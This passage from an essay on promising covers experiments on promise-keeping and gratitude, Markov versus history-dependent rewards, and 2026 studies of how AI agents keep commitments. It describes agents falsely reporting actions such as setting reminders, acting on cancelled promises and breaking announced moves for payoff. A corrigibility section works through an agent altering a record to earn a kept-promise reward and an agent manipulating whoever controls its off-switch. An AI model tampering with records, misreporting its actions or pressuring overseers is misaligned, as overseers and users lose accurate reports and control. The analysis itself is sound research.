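People also keep promises in more ordinary settings. *Promises on the go* (2023) describes two experiments with 406 students at a German cafeteria. In the first, participants received €4, and 63% of those who promised to pay back at least half did so, although breaking the promise had no foreseeable negative consequences. In a control group that simply decided whether to return money, 22% paid any back. Urban (2025), in *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest*, reports that a voluntary promise to be honest reduced lying in three experiments with 7,200 people in Norway and the United States.

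These studies show that a promise can change behaviour when nobody can enforce it. They don't show why, because the students who promised to return the money may also have thought the experimenters expected them to.

### Returning a kindness

The evidence from the best-known experiments on gratitude is less secure. In *Gratitude and prosocial behavior*, Bartlett and DeSteno (2006) arranged for participants to receive help from someone who later asked them for an unpleasant favour. Grateful participants put more effort into the favour than people who were in a good mood. Gratitude explained the extra effort better than an awareness that one ought to return favours.

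In a second experiment, grateful participants also did more for a stranger who had not helped them. In a third, the experimenters reminded participants where their good feeling had come from, and the extra help for strangers disappeared. This would fit the view that gratitude is owed to a particular benefactor, and that people who remember whom they are grateful to don't treat the feeling as a reason to help someone else.

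However, Peng, Malafosse and colleagues (2019), in *Gratitude, Indebtedness, and Reciprocity*, repeated the first experiment and did not get the same result. People who had received help were no more likely to return it, and neither gratitude nor indebtedness was associated with doing so. FORRT's *Gratitude and Prosocial Behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this attempt, so the reminder experiment may never have been tested independently.

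Another team repeated a 2006 study of gratitude by the psychologist Tsang and also failed to find the pattern that Bartlett and DeSteno reported. Their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter* treats this failure as tentative because the order of the materials may have affected the answers. The clearer, main result was that participants felt more grateful to a helper who meant well, but not more indebted, as most philosophers would expect.

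It is unclear whether grateful people favour their benefactors or are more generous to everyone. Wormwood, Bartlett and colleagues (2012) found that grateful participants chose to spend time with a benefactor and made an effort to include that person, even when doing so left them worse off. But in an experiment by DeSteno, described in Northeastern University's *Gratitude and financial virtue*, grateful participants gave away 25% more money in a game whether or not they had met the other players.

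A 2017 meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues combined 91 studies and found a moderate correlation of 0.37 between gratitude and helping. Most research on gratitude doesn't distinguish it from indebtedness, so some of that correlation may reflect people helping because they feel they owe something in return.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

None of the laboratory games tests Ross's example, in which breaking a promise does slightly more good than keeping it. In Vanberg's game, the two players together get €20 on average if the dictator rolls and €14 otherwise, so a utilitarian would tell every dictator to roll, with or without a promise. In these games, keeping a promise conflicts with the promisor's own interest, so the results can't show whether people would keep a promise at the expense of the general good.

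Vanberg's dictators rolled more often for their own promisee than for the disappointed stranger. This counts against one consequentialist explanation of Ross's conviction, that promises seem binding in themselves only because we have learned to associate breaking them with disappointing people. If that were the only reason, the dictators should have rolled equally often for both. But the result fits Hooker's view as well as Ross's, because people who have learned Hooker's rules will also care whether they made a promise.

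Vanberg's result supports Ross's description of a promise as a tie to one particular person. The support is limited, because 27% of the dictators who had promised their recipient broke the promise for an extra €4. In the experiment by Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, between 42% and 49% did so for an extra €2. Some of them may have thought they were doing wrong. The games recorded what people chose when they had money to lose, whereas Ross appealed to "what we really think", by which he meant what thoughtful people believe.

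People who judge somebody else's promise have less reason to excuse a breach. Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Norm-Based Enforcement of Promises*, asked people to imagine watching someone break a promise and let them punish that person at their own expense. Their reasons for punishing seemed to have the same structure as people's reasons for keeping promises. People who compare AI systems' responses also judge from outside, and they may have the same concerns. But Vanberg's dictators could read the earlier conversation to learn who had promised what, and a rater who sees only the final response cannot.

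## What a state must record before it can stand in for a history

Anyone who trains an artificial agent by scoring its behaviour has to decide whether the scores will depend on past facts, such as who promised what to whom. Computer scientists have a precise model for working out what goes wrong if the scores ignore them, and how much information about the past would be enough.

### Scores that ignore the past

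A Markov decision process is a model with a set of states, a set of acts, and probabilities for where each act will lead from each state. At every step the agent receives a reward, which is a number, and it tries to get the highest expected total, in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step is worth 9 now. A policy is a rule for choosing acts, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error.

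A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the act and the next state, while a history-based reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

In the envelope case, the same state *s* follows a past in which you promised Ana and a past in which you promised Ben. Let *x* be the Markov reward for giving the envelope to Ana in *s*, and *y* the reward for giving it to Ben. A designer who wants to reward you for keeping your promise needs both of these to be true:

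- *x* > *y*, for the past in which you promised Ana
- *y* > *x*, for the past in which you promised Ben

No values of *x* and *y* satisfy both conditions. If they are equal, you may do either act, which the promise was supposed to rule out.

Rewards at other times don't help. The designer could reward you for making the promise, but you keep that reward whoever gets the envelope. The designer could also reward what happens afterwards, but once Ana has the envelope, the world is in the same state whichever promise you made, so you can expect the same later rewards.

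Remembering the promise doesn't help either. Suppose *x* is 10 and *y* is 9. You get 10 after either past if you always choose Ana, but if you keep your promise you get 10 after one past and 9 after the other. Training on these rewards would teach you to ignore what you remember.

### Adding the promisee to the state

The difficulty disappears if the state includes one more variable, the name of the person you promised.

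| State | Reward for giving to Ana | Reward for giving to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, and you promised Ana | 10 | 0 |
| *s*, and you promised Ben | 0 | 10 |

The reward is now Markov because it depends only on the current state. That state includes a fact about last spring, which makes it a little like a history, but it leaves out everything else that happened then.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and has not yet been served. If the state records only what people are asking for now, the robot may learn always to make coffee or never to make it, depending on how often people want it and how large the penalty is for making it. Suppose a wanted cup earns 10 points, an unwanted cup earns nothing, and making either one loses 3 points. If someone is waiting half the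 time, always making coffee earns 5 − 3 = 2 points on average. If someone is waiting a tenth of the time, it earns 1 − 3 = −2, so the robot does better never making any. Adding a single variable for "ordered and not yet served" lets the robot make coffee only when someone is waiting for it.

Choosing the variable by hand is easy in this example but not in general. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove automated the choice in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). The designer specifies the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and an algorithm constructs an ordinary Markov decision process whose states include the extra information.

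The logic adds two operators, "previously" and "since", to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "*P* since *Q*" means that *Q* was true at some point and that *P* has been true ever since. This suits promises well. You still owe Ana the envelope if "you have not handed it over and she has not released you" has been true since you promised it to her. The designer can attach a reward to that formula without deciding how the agent will keep track of whether it is true.

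*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives the conditions that make the constructed process equivalent to the original. Each expanded state is an original state plus some information about the past. The available acts and their outcome probabilities are unchanged, and the reward in an expanded state equals the reward for the history that led there. Any policy for the expanded states then corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original problem with the same expected total reward, so solving the expanded problem solves the original one.

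In the simplest example, there are two states, and the agent earns a reward the first time it reaches the second state but never again. For the reward to depend only on the current state, each state must also record whether the agent has reached the second state before. This one bit of memory doubles the number of states to four: the starting state before any visit, the first visit, the starting state after a visit, and later visits. Only the first visit earns a reward.

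### Counting what a promise-keeper has to remember

One variable is enough for one envelope and one promise, but the memory grows with the number of promises you might have made. If all that matters is whether each promise is open, ten possible promises need ten two-valued variables, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

A release needs no new value. Once Ana has released you, you owe her no more than if you had never promised, so her entry can go back to "no promise". If Riedener and Schwind are right that you may owe an apology or other amends for a broken promise, the entry needs a third value, "broken and not yet made good". A conditional promise, such as one to give Ana the envelope if she passes her exam, needs a fourth, "condition not yet settled".

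| What you keep track of | Values for each promise | Combinations for ten promises |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is open | 2 | 1,024 |
| Also whether you broke it and still owe amends | 3 | 59,049 |
| Also whether it is waiting on a condition | 4 | 1,048,576 |

Recording one of four values for each promise takes two bits, so an agent that stores only its own situation needs 20 bits for ten promises. A planner that lists every state has to deal with up to about a million times as many states once those promises are included. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of promises, while the agent's record grows in proportion to it.

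If you have promised the same envelope to both Ana and Ben, and you think the earlier promise takes priority, the state must record the order of the promises as well as the promises themselves. Ten open promises can come in 3,628,800 different orders. If you can owe Ana any number of lifts, the state must include a running count, because no finite set of values is enough.

You can delete an entry for reparation once you have made up for the harm. But if Kant was right that nobody can fully discharge a duty of gratitude, an entry for Ana's kindness in nursing you stays on the list permanently. That entry would also have to record her motives, since you would owe her little if she had nursed you only to put you in her debt.

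All of this is still far less than a complete history. If any one of ten things can happen each day, there are 10³⁰ possible histories after 30 days. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that with so many histories, it may be infeasible even to write down a policy that depends on the history.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out which differences between histories an agent can safely forget when its preferences may depend on its whole past. The agent can merge two histories if they end in the same physical state, it is indifferent between them whatever plan it goes on to follow, and they remain equivalent when the same next step is added to both. Haskell proves that the memory left after all such merging is the smallest that still lets the agent evaluate its preferences one step at a time. Under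 some further conditions, the best policy using this reduced memory is also best for an agent that remembers everything.

By this test, a state can usually leave out whether you promised Ana the envelope in March or in April. But it must record a promise to give it to her if she passes her exam, even if that promise doesn't change what you do today, because if she passes tomorrow, you will have a duty you wouldn't have had without it.

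Haskell's test can keep more distinctions between histories than you need for making choices. Suppose you think your life is slightly worse because you broke a promise years ago to someone who has since died, and that nothing can now be done about it. You would not be indifferent between that past and one in which you kept the promise, so the test keeps the two histories separate, although you would act the same way after both.

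### Learning what to remember

Engineers often store this kind of memory in a reward machine, which moves between a fixed number of conditions as events happen and gives out rewards based on its current condition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes an agent that has to collect ore and take it to a marketplace. It earns 1 on arrival if it collected gold and 1.1 if it collected platinum. The marketplace is the same either way, so the machine has to record which ore the agent collected. The paper extends standard reward machines, which can give out only fixed amounts, to rewards that vary randomly.

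An agent can also learn what to remember. Gaon and Brafman's agent saves the sequences of events that led to a reward and those that didn't. A separate algorithm then looks for a simple machine that tells the two sets apart, and the agent adds the machine's current condition to its state. Gaon and Brafman prove that one version of this method eventually finds the best policy if the rewarded histories fit a pattern that a finite machine can recognise. The proof assumes that the agent can keep trying every act in every state.

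It also relies on rewards that already depend on the right facts. A robot can learn that orders matter because it earns nothing for coffee that nobody ordered. An agent could likewise learn to keep track of promisees if it earned less for giving Ben an envelope it had promised to Ana, but whoever gave out the rewards would have to know about the promise.

Working backwards from behaviour is harder. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to infer a reward machine from what an agent does after different histories. Several machines can produce the same behaviour, so the method selects the one with the fewest conditions. If you always give envelopes to the people you promised them to, an observer can work out that you keep track of promises, but not whether you also remember which month you made each one.

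### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Memory can be necessary even when everyone knows what you have promised. Suppose you have promised to help Ana and Ben each move house this weekend, one on Saturday and the other on Sunday, in whichever order suits you. The state records the day but not whom you have already helped. A designer gives you a Markov reward of *a*₁ for helping Ana on Saturday, *a*₂ for helping her on Sunday, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for helping Ben on the same days.

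| Saturday | Sunday | Total reward | Both promises kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | *a*₁ + *b*₂ | Yes |
| Ben | Ana | *b*₁ + *a*₂ | Yes |
| Ana | Ana | *a*₁ + *a*₂ | No |
| Ben | Ben | *b*₁ + *b*₂ | No |

Each of the four rewards appears once in the top two totals and once in the bottom two, so the two pairs add up to the same amount. The top totals therefore cannot both be higher than both of the bottom ones.

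Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a task of the same form, in which an agent has to choose each of two acts in exactly one of two states. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. They consider three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and acts. For each, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. The envelope case is of the third kind, since it ranks "promised Ana, gave to Ana" above "promised Ana, gave to Ben" and reverses the order of the two gifts when the promise was to Ben.

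Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it compares them with every policy that differs from one of them by a single act. It calculates how often each policy would visit each state, then solves a set of linear inequalities requiring the acceptable policies to earn more reward. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three acts, and in nearly every setting some tasks could not be expressed. Tasks were harder to express when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

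A designer can often get around such a result by requiring less. If you just need to keep both promises, the designer can reward you only for helping Ana on Saturday and Ben on Sunday. You lose the choice of order that your friends had left to you, but both of them still get help.

That solution isn't available in the envelope case, where the right act depends on which promise you made. The closest result in Abel and colleagues' paper is that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments with the same states and acts, although no single reward works in all of them. If we treat the two pasts as two environments, rewarding you for giving the envelope to Ana works in one, and rewarding you for giving it to Ben works in the other. The state therefore needs the extra variable recording your promise only if the designer has to choose the reward before finding out which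 promise you made, or wants to use the same reward for many agents with different pasts.

### Plans that have to remember themselves

Memory can also matter when none of an agent's aims refers to the past. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that values both work and play but discounts them at different rates. A day's play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while a day's work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. The agent adds the two values together.

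| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent will face the same choice, make the same calculation and play again. If it does this every day, it ends up with the worst plan in the table.

To follow the best plan, the agent must remember that it has already played. Pitis proves that no Markov reward can combine arbitrary aims with different discount rates while satisfying a few plausible conditions, including that today's preferences about tomorrow match the preferences the agent will have tomorrow. The solution is to give each aim a weight and reduce it every day at that aim's own discount rate. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing again and then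 working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so the agent works. It has to store only one weight for each aim, however long its history.

This is more like a resolution than a promise, because nobody else has a claim on the agent. Pitis is uneasy about letting the first day's preferences govern all later ones, and compares it to a generation being stuck with its ancestors' wishes. He suggests letting the old weights fade gradually. That seems sensible for a resolution, but a promise to Ana shouldn't fade just because you have come to care less about it, though she can release you from it.

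### A promised value in place of a history

A single number can also replace the history in some dealings between two parties. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who pays a worker over many steps. The employer sees the results of the worker's acts but not the acts themselves, and both plan ahead.

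The employer can do better by taking the past into account. Suppose a worker can reach the same state in two ways, and the employer prefers one of them. A policy that depends only on the current state has to pay the worker the same afterwards in both cases. A history-dependent policy can threaten to pay little to a worker who got there the other way. Bollini and colleagues also show that finding the best policy that depends only on the current state is computationally intractable, even approximately, but that they can compute a nearly optimal history-dependent policy efficiently.

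Bollini and colleagues use what they call promise-form policies. At each step the employer tracks one number, the promise, which is the total benefit the worker can expect from now on by following the plan. Say the promise is 10 and today's work costs the worker 4. The employer can pay 6 today and carry forward a promise of 8, since 6 − 4 + 8 = 10, or pay 14 and carry forward a promise of 0. If today's results are uncertain, the payments and later promises have to average out to the right total. Bollini and colleagues prove that some policy of this form is as good for the employer as any policy that uses the full history.

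The 2026 paper on subprocess constraints uses a similar method for agents that must balance reward against cost. The agent starts with a target for each and chooses its next action as events unfold, so the whole policy doesn't have to be written down in advance.

Bollini and colleagues need to record only one number because their worker cares only about the total. Ross would say this leaves out part of what a promise is, since he thought you owe the particular service you promised and should not substitute a slightly better one. An employer following a promise-form policy could freely make that substitution. To keep a promise to give someone a particular envelope, you would have to remember which envelope it was as well as its value.

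The model also assumes that the employer sticks to the policy. Bollini and colleagues contrast their work with other studies in which the employer has to choose the best contract afresh at every state. That employer can't make threats, because it would have no reason to carry them out later, so policies without memory are enough. Hodgson's perfect act utilitarians are like that employer, because they also decide afresh each time. An employer needs to remember its promises only if they can affect what it does.

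### Altering the record

So far the extra variable has always recorded the past correctly. But a real record of your promise might be a note in a drawer, which someone could change.

Steven Byrnes's 2021 post *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argued that an AI system that lets people switch it off can't have preferences only about future states. It must also have preferences about other things, such as what happens along the way. One commenter replied that states contain records. If a logbook recorded every event as it happened, a preference about the whole course of events could become a preference about what the logbook will contain in the distant future.

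Byrnes answered by considering two extremes. If the system can hack the logbook, it will. If nobody can ever tamper with the logbook, it is more helpful to describe the system as having preferences about histories, with the logbook as a detail of how its designers gave it those preferences.

In the envelope case, suppose an agent gets 10 points if the record ends up showing a kept promise, plus 1 point for each unit of welfare the envelope produces. The agent promised the envelope to Ana, who would get 10 units of welfare from it, while Ben would get 13. The agent loses 1 point for changing the name in the record.

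| What the agent does | Welfare | Record shows a kept promise | Cost of altering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to Ana | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Gives to Ben, leaves the record alone | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gives to Ben, changes the name to his | 13 | 10 | −1 | 22 |

The agent does best by giving the envelope to Ben and altering the record. If the 10 points depended on whether it had really kept its promise, it would get 20 for giving the envelope to Ana and at most 13 for giving it to Ben.

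The proofs about expanded states assume that the agent can't directly edit the variable added to the state. In Gaon and Brafman's model, that variable changes in a fixed way as the agent acts. If the agent can rewrite the variable, two agents with different pasts can reach the same expanded state. We then can't infer from the variable what happened, and the equivalence with the history-based reward fails.

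The commenter who suggested the logbook thought the world contains so many records that nobody could secretly alter them all consistently. This is more reassuring about public events than about a private promise, such as the one in Ross's deathbed case, where the only record may be the promisor's memory.

Byrnes's own proposal relies less on records. His system would judge how well a whole plan fits a concept such as "the humans will remain in control". A plan to disempower people and restore their power later would fit "the humans will end up in control" but not "the humans will remain in control". Similarly, an agent that asked "would I be keeping my promise to Ana?" would reject the plan to pay Ben and alter the record, because it would know what it was planning.

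The logbook commenter objected that a system good at making plans would find ways to fool whatever recognises the concept. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. The idea of saving it is in her own head, but she would turn down a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. He accepted that a system might understand a concept differently from its designers in unfamiliar cases, and that how it would learn the right one is an open question. His proposal protects the record from an agent that knows the truth, but the agent must still remember correctly, when it plans, whom it promised.

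Even a complete and accurate history may not be enough. A second commenter pointed out that whether you can switch a system off depends on whether it *would* stop if you pressed the switch, and you may never press it. On Pettit's account, fidelity also depends on what you would have done in other circumstances. In two histories with the same events, you might give Ana the envelope as you promised, although in one of them you would have given it to Ben if he had offered you a lift. You show fidelity only in the other history, but a record of events wouldn't distinguish the two.

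This commenter also worried that a system that merely prefers the switch and its own behaviour to match could bring about a match by manipulating the person who decides whether to press the switch. An agent could treat a promise similarly. If being released scores as well as keeping its word, the agent has a reason to pester Ana until she gives in. To prevent this, the agent would have to clear the entry for a promise only when the promisee had freely released the agent from it.

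In theory, a ranking of states can replace a ranking of histories even if the states contain no explicit record of the past. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact position and motion of every particle in 2050 determine everything that happened before. Two different pasts would then never lead to exactly the same state, so the strict envelope case would be impossible. Byrnes mentions this but regards it as an irrelevant technicality, because a preference for telling the truth now would turn into an unfathomably complicated preference about atoms. That preference would represent the agent's values, but nobody could implement it.

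### Preferences that fit any behaviour

Preferences over histories raise a different problem, which Byrnes takes from a 2018 post by Rohin Shah. Whatever an agent does, some preference over histories is compatible with it.

In Byrnes's example, a customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for a mushroom one, and another to go back to pineapple. He keeps swapping, paying a cent each time. If he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting his money. But if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he is getting cheap entertainment. His behaviour shows that he is failing to get what he wants only if we assume something about what he wants.

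The same method works for any behaviour. Take a complete description of what an agent would do after each possible history, and give the agent one point whenever it does what the description says and none otherwise. The agent gets the highest possible score by doing what it would do anyway. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* mentions a creature that just twitches, which also maximises a score of this kind. So does someone who breaks every promise, if the score gives a point for "promised Ana, gave to Ben". Knowing that an agent has preferences over histories therefore gives Ana no reason to expect the envelope. Philosophers have made a similar complaint about consequentializing.

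Preferences over histories become informative when we limit what they can depend on. Suppose the score can depend only on whether you promised the envelope to Ana or Ben and which of them gets it. After each promise, the score could be higher if Ana gets it, higher if Ben gets it, or the same either way. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 possible patterns of preference, including one on which you prefer that Ana gets it whichever promise you made.

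If we also require that names don't matter, swapping Ana and Ben throughout a history leaves its score unchanged. "Promised Ana, gave to Ana" must then score the same as "promised Ben, gave to Ben", and the two broken promises must score the same as each other. You can only prefer to keep your promise, prefer to break it, or be indifferent between the two. If you turn down a bribe to give Ana's envelope to Ben, we can predict that you would also prefer to keep a promise to Ben.

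If the state doesn't record the promise, however, the same requirement makes a Markov reward equal for *x* and *y*, so you would again have to choose by tossing a coin. Ana and Ben are in the same position in the present state, so swapping their names leaves the state unchanged and turns *x* into *y*.

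## How AI agents treat their own promises

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as booking a room, as well as write replies. It usually has the information that a Markov reward leaves out, because the text it works from includes the earlier conversation. Suppose an agent tells Ana that it will send her the envelope on Friday, but still doesn't send it. The agent may have had no means of sending anything, so it could never have kept the promise. It may have lost track of the promise. It may have let Ben cancel the promise, although only Ana could. Or the promise may have been in the text it was working from, and it did something else because that brought a higher reward.

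Researchers tested all of these in 2026. They compared what agents said with what the agents did, so the results don't depend on whether a machine can have moral duties.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Most chatbots run only when a user writes to them. If one says "I'll remind you tomorrow", nothing will be running tomorrow to send the reminder. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an empty commitment. The agent may lack the right tool, as when it offers to email a summary but can't send email. It may not be running at the right time. Or it may promise something on behalf of a person it can't direct, as in "A colleague will call you back". If you know what tools the agent has, you can detect an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it, whereas you have to wait to find out whether somebody will break an ordinary promise.

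Tang and colleagues collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and tested them in five set-ups. The model had no tools in the first and basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator, in the second. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass tasks to human staff. The models were Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B (from 2024), Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B, all small models that anyone can download.

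When these models had no tools and nobody told them what they could do between messages, 45.9% of their responses failed. The model made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses, and in the other 8.7% it reported an action that never happened, such as setting a reminder. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen to 59.7% for Ministral. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model that was new in autumn 2026, failed in 4.4% of responses. It usually said it couldn't do what the user wanted. Tang and colleagues also used GPT-6.1 Sol to label all the responses, including its own, but it would have had to overlook a great many of its own failures to produce a gap this large.

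The 45.9% failure rate is probably somewhat high, because two people who checked a sample of the labels often read responses labeled as empty commitments as honest refusals or questions. Counting every such disagreement as a success would lower the rate to 31.5%. The researchers also wrote just over half of the requests themselves, and the failure rate was lower, at 26.2%, on commands taken from a collection for voice assistants.

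They then tried three remedies and measured how often each led the models to refuse requests they could have fulfilled, which they call over-refusal. The table gives changes in percentage points. Without tools, the models could not fulfill any of the requests, so they could not over-refuse.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools (45.9% before) | Failures, with a scheduler (14.8% before) | Over-refusals, with a scheduler |
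|---|---|---|---|
| State what the system can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct the model to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The first remedy, rewriting to remove the promise, is easy to apply, but it is enough only when the model can't keep the promise. A model with a scheduler can keep a promise to remind you at nine to pay the rent, provided that it sets the reminder. In 7.6% of the promises that needed such a step, the model didn't take it. Removing the promise in these cases avoids a false assurance, but you still don't get the reminder.

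### Promises that the agent loses track of

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents can remember to do something later. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps, with errands such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some errands carry over from one day to another, and some change after the agent is first told about them. The score reaches 100% only if the agent does every errand when it is due and nothing else.

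They tried eight models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4, in eight arrangements. The best arrangement averaged 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with it. In every arrangement, the models completed at most half of the errands that carried over between days and at most 47.2% of those that had changed. Letting an agent keep a to-do list raised the average score from 60.0% to 62.8% and reduced wrongly timed or mistaken actions from 199 to 134. But the models completed fewer of the errands that carried over, 37.5%, down from 44.6%. Some failures weren't strictly forgetting, because the agent had to look for a message and never looked.

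Unlike these errands, the tasks in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) were promised. The researchers simulated a workplace chat in which, for example, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Other people chat and ask it questions, and eventually a message announces that the agenda is final. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise, so it is the same in every version. They built 1,440 of these episodes, used a quarter to adjust their methods, and reported results on the rest.

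The study tested six models: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. When nobody cancelled the promise, Llama failed to keep it 64% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 36% and Qwen3.5-9B 8%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 17% of the time, but only on one task, where it had to post an announcement whose text nobody had supplied and reasonably asked for the text instead.

An agent can also act on a promise after being released from it. In one episode, Alice cancels a room booking, and the agent answers, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday." A few messages later the agenda is final, and the agent books Maple anyway. Qwen3.5-9B made this kind of error in 69% of the episodes in which the person who had made the request cancelled it directly.

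### Who can cancel a promise

Wei and colleagues, like Owens, give the promisee the power of release. They extend it to anyone whom the promisee or the organisation's policy authorises, and say that these people have "standing". Alice's manager doesn't have standing merely by being senior to her. A colleague who reports that Alice has changed her mind doesn't have it either, but the agent should then ask Alice.

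An agent can therefore make two opposite mistakes. It can drop a promise because someone without the standing to cancel it said to, or it can carry out a promise that someone with that standing has cancelled. The researchers measured both, because an agent that never dropped a promise would avoid the first mistake but make the second whenever a promise was validly cancelled.

When the models had no policy to follow, the small ones often carried out cancelled promises. Qwen3.5-9B did so 67% of the time and Gemma 53%. The larger Qwen did so only 4% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol never did, but when an ordinary colleague directly told them to drop a promise, they did so in 89% and 83% of episodes, respectively. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction at least 67% of the time, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so 8% of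 the time.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models different pieces of information to find out what each was missing. The table shows the two mistakes for two of the models.

| What the researchers supplied | Gemma: carried out a cancelled promise | Gemma: dropped a promise wrongly | Qwen3.8-27B: carried out a cancelled promise | Qwen3.8-27B: dropped a promise wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 19% | 4% | 64% |
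| One sentence on who can release a promise | 46% | 13% | 6% | 37% |
| A record of the promise and whom the agent owes it to | 74% | 3% | 9% | 10% |
| The same record, updated after a valid release | 32% | 3% | 0% | 10% |

The rule helped the larger Qwen, which had kept track of events but obeyed the wrong people. Naming the promisee helped both models ignore those people, but it made Gemma more likely to carry out cancelled promises. The record still listed the promise as open and owed to Alice after she had cancelled it, so Gemma kept it. The entry for a promise in an expanded state likewise has to change when the promisee releases you. Llama was an exception, since it still carried out cancelled promises when the record was updated.

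In real use, nobody would keep such a record for the models, so the researchers let five of them keep their own. With this ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out only 6% of the cancelled promises, Gemma carried out 4% and GPT-6 Luna carried out none. But without a rule about who could cancel a promise, the models often recorded cancellations by the wrong people as valid. GPT-6 Luna did this in 42% of cases and Llama in 85%. The models then wrongly dropped more promises than they had without a ledger.

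Combining the ledger with a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel gave the best results. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of the episodes correctly with both, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, which could be chance. Letting two of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, reason before acting had a similar effect to the ledger without the policy. With reasoning, Gemma carried out 9% of cancelled promises instead of 53%, but it obeyed the wrong people more often.

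The chats were artificial, and only the promisee ever answered the agent's questions. Even so, they distinguish remembering what has happened to a promise from knowing whose word counts. A promise-keeper needs both, and being able to do one didn't help the models do the other.

### Promises that the agent disregards

An agent can also know everything relevant and still not do what it said. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave each model the rules of a game, a move it had supposedly announced, and the other players' announcements, then asked for its actual move. The model's announcement was in the same short prompt as the question, so it did not have to remember it.

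Nine models played six games with two to four other players, and their moves differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%. The others, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, ranged from 54.0% to 68.2%. These were leading models when the study appeared in April, but by December 2026 all were about a year old or older.

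Some of the deviations are hard to object to. In one game, three people fish in a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. You have announced that you will take two and the others four each, which makes ten, so nobody gets anything if everyone keeps their word. If you take one instead, you save the lake and still get a fish. Shi and colleagues count this as breaking a promise, but they separate it from deviations that benefit you at the group's expense, such as announcing a cheap dish and then ordering an expensive one when everyone is splitting the bill. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm it.

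Another model, GPT-5.1, classified the explanations that players gave for 20,428 deviations. In about half, the player never mentioned its announcement. In another 30%, it described the change neutrally, for instance as adjusting its plan. In only about 16% did it write of breaking its word or reason strategically about the announcements. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took five fish after announcing none, and wrote that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, which weakens the evidence that players who never mentioned their announcements gave them no weight.

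A bigger problem with treating these as broken promises is that the researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make their own. If a promise binds you because you chose to make it, as Shiffrin and Raz think, you aren't bound by one that somebody else attributes to you. The prompt also told the models that their goal was to maximise their payout, so the 56.6% mainly shows that an announcement doesn't stop a model from following that instruction.

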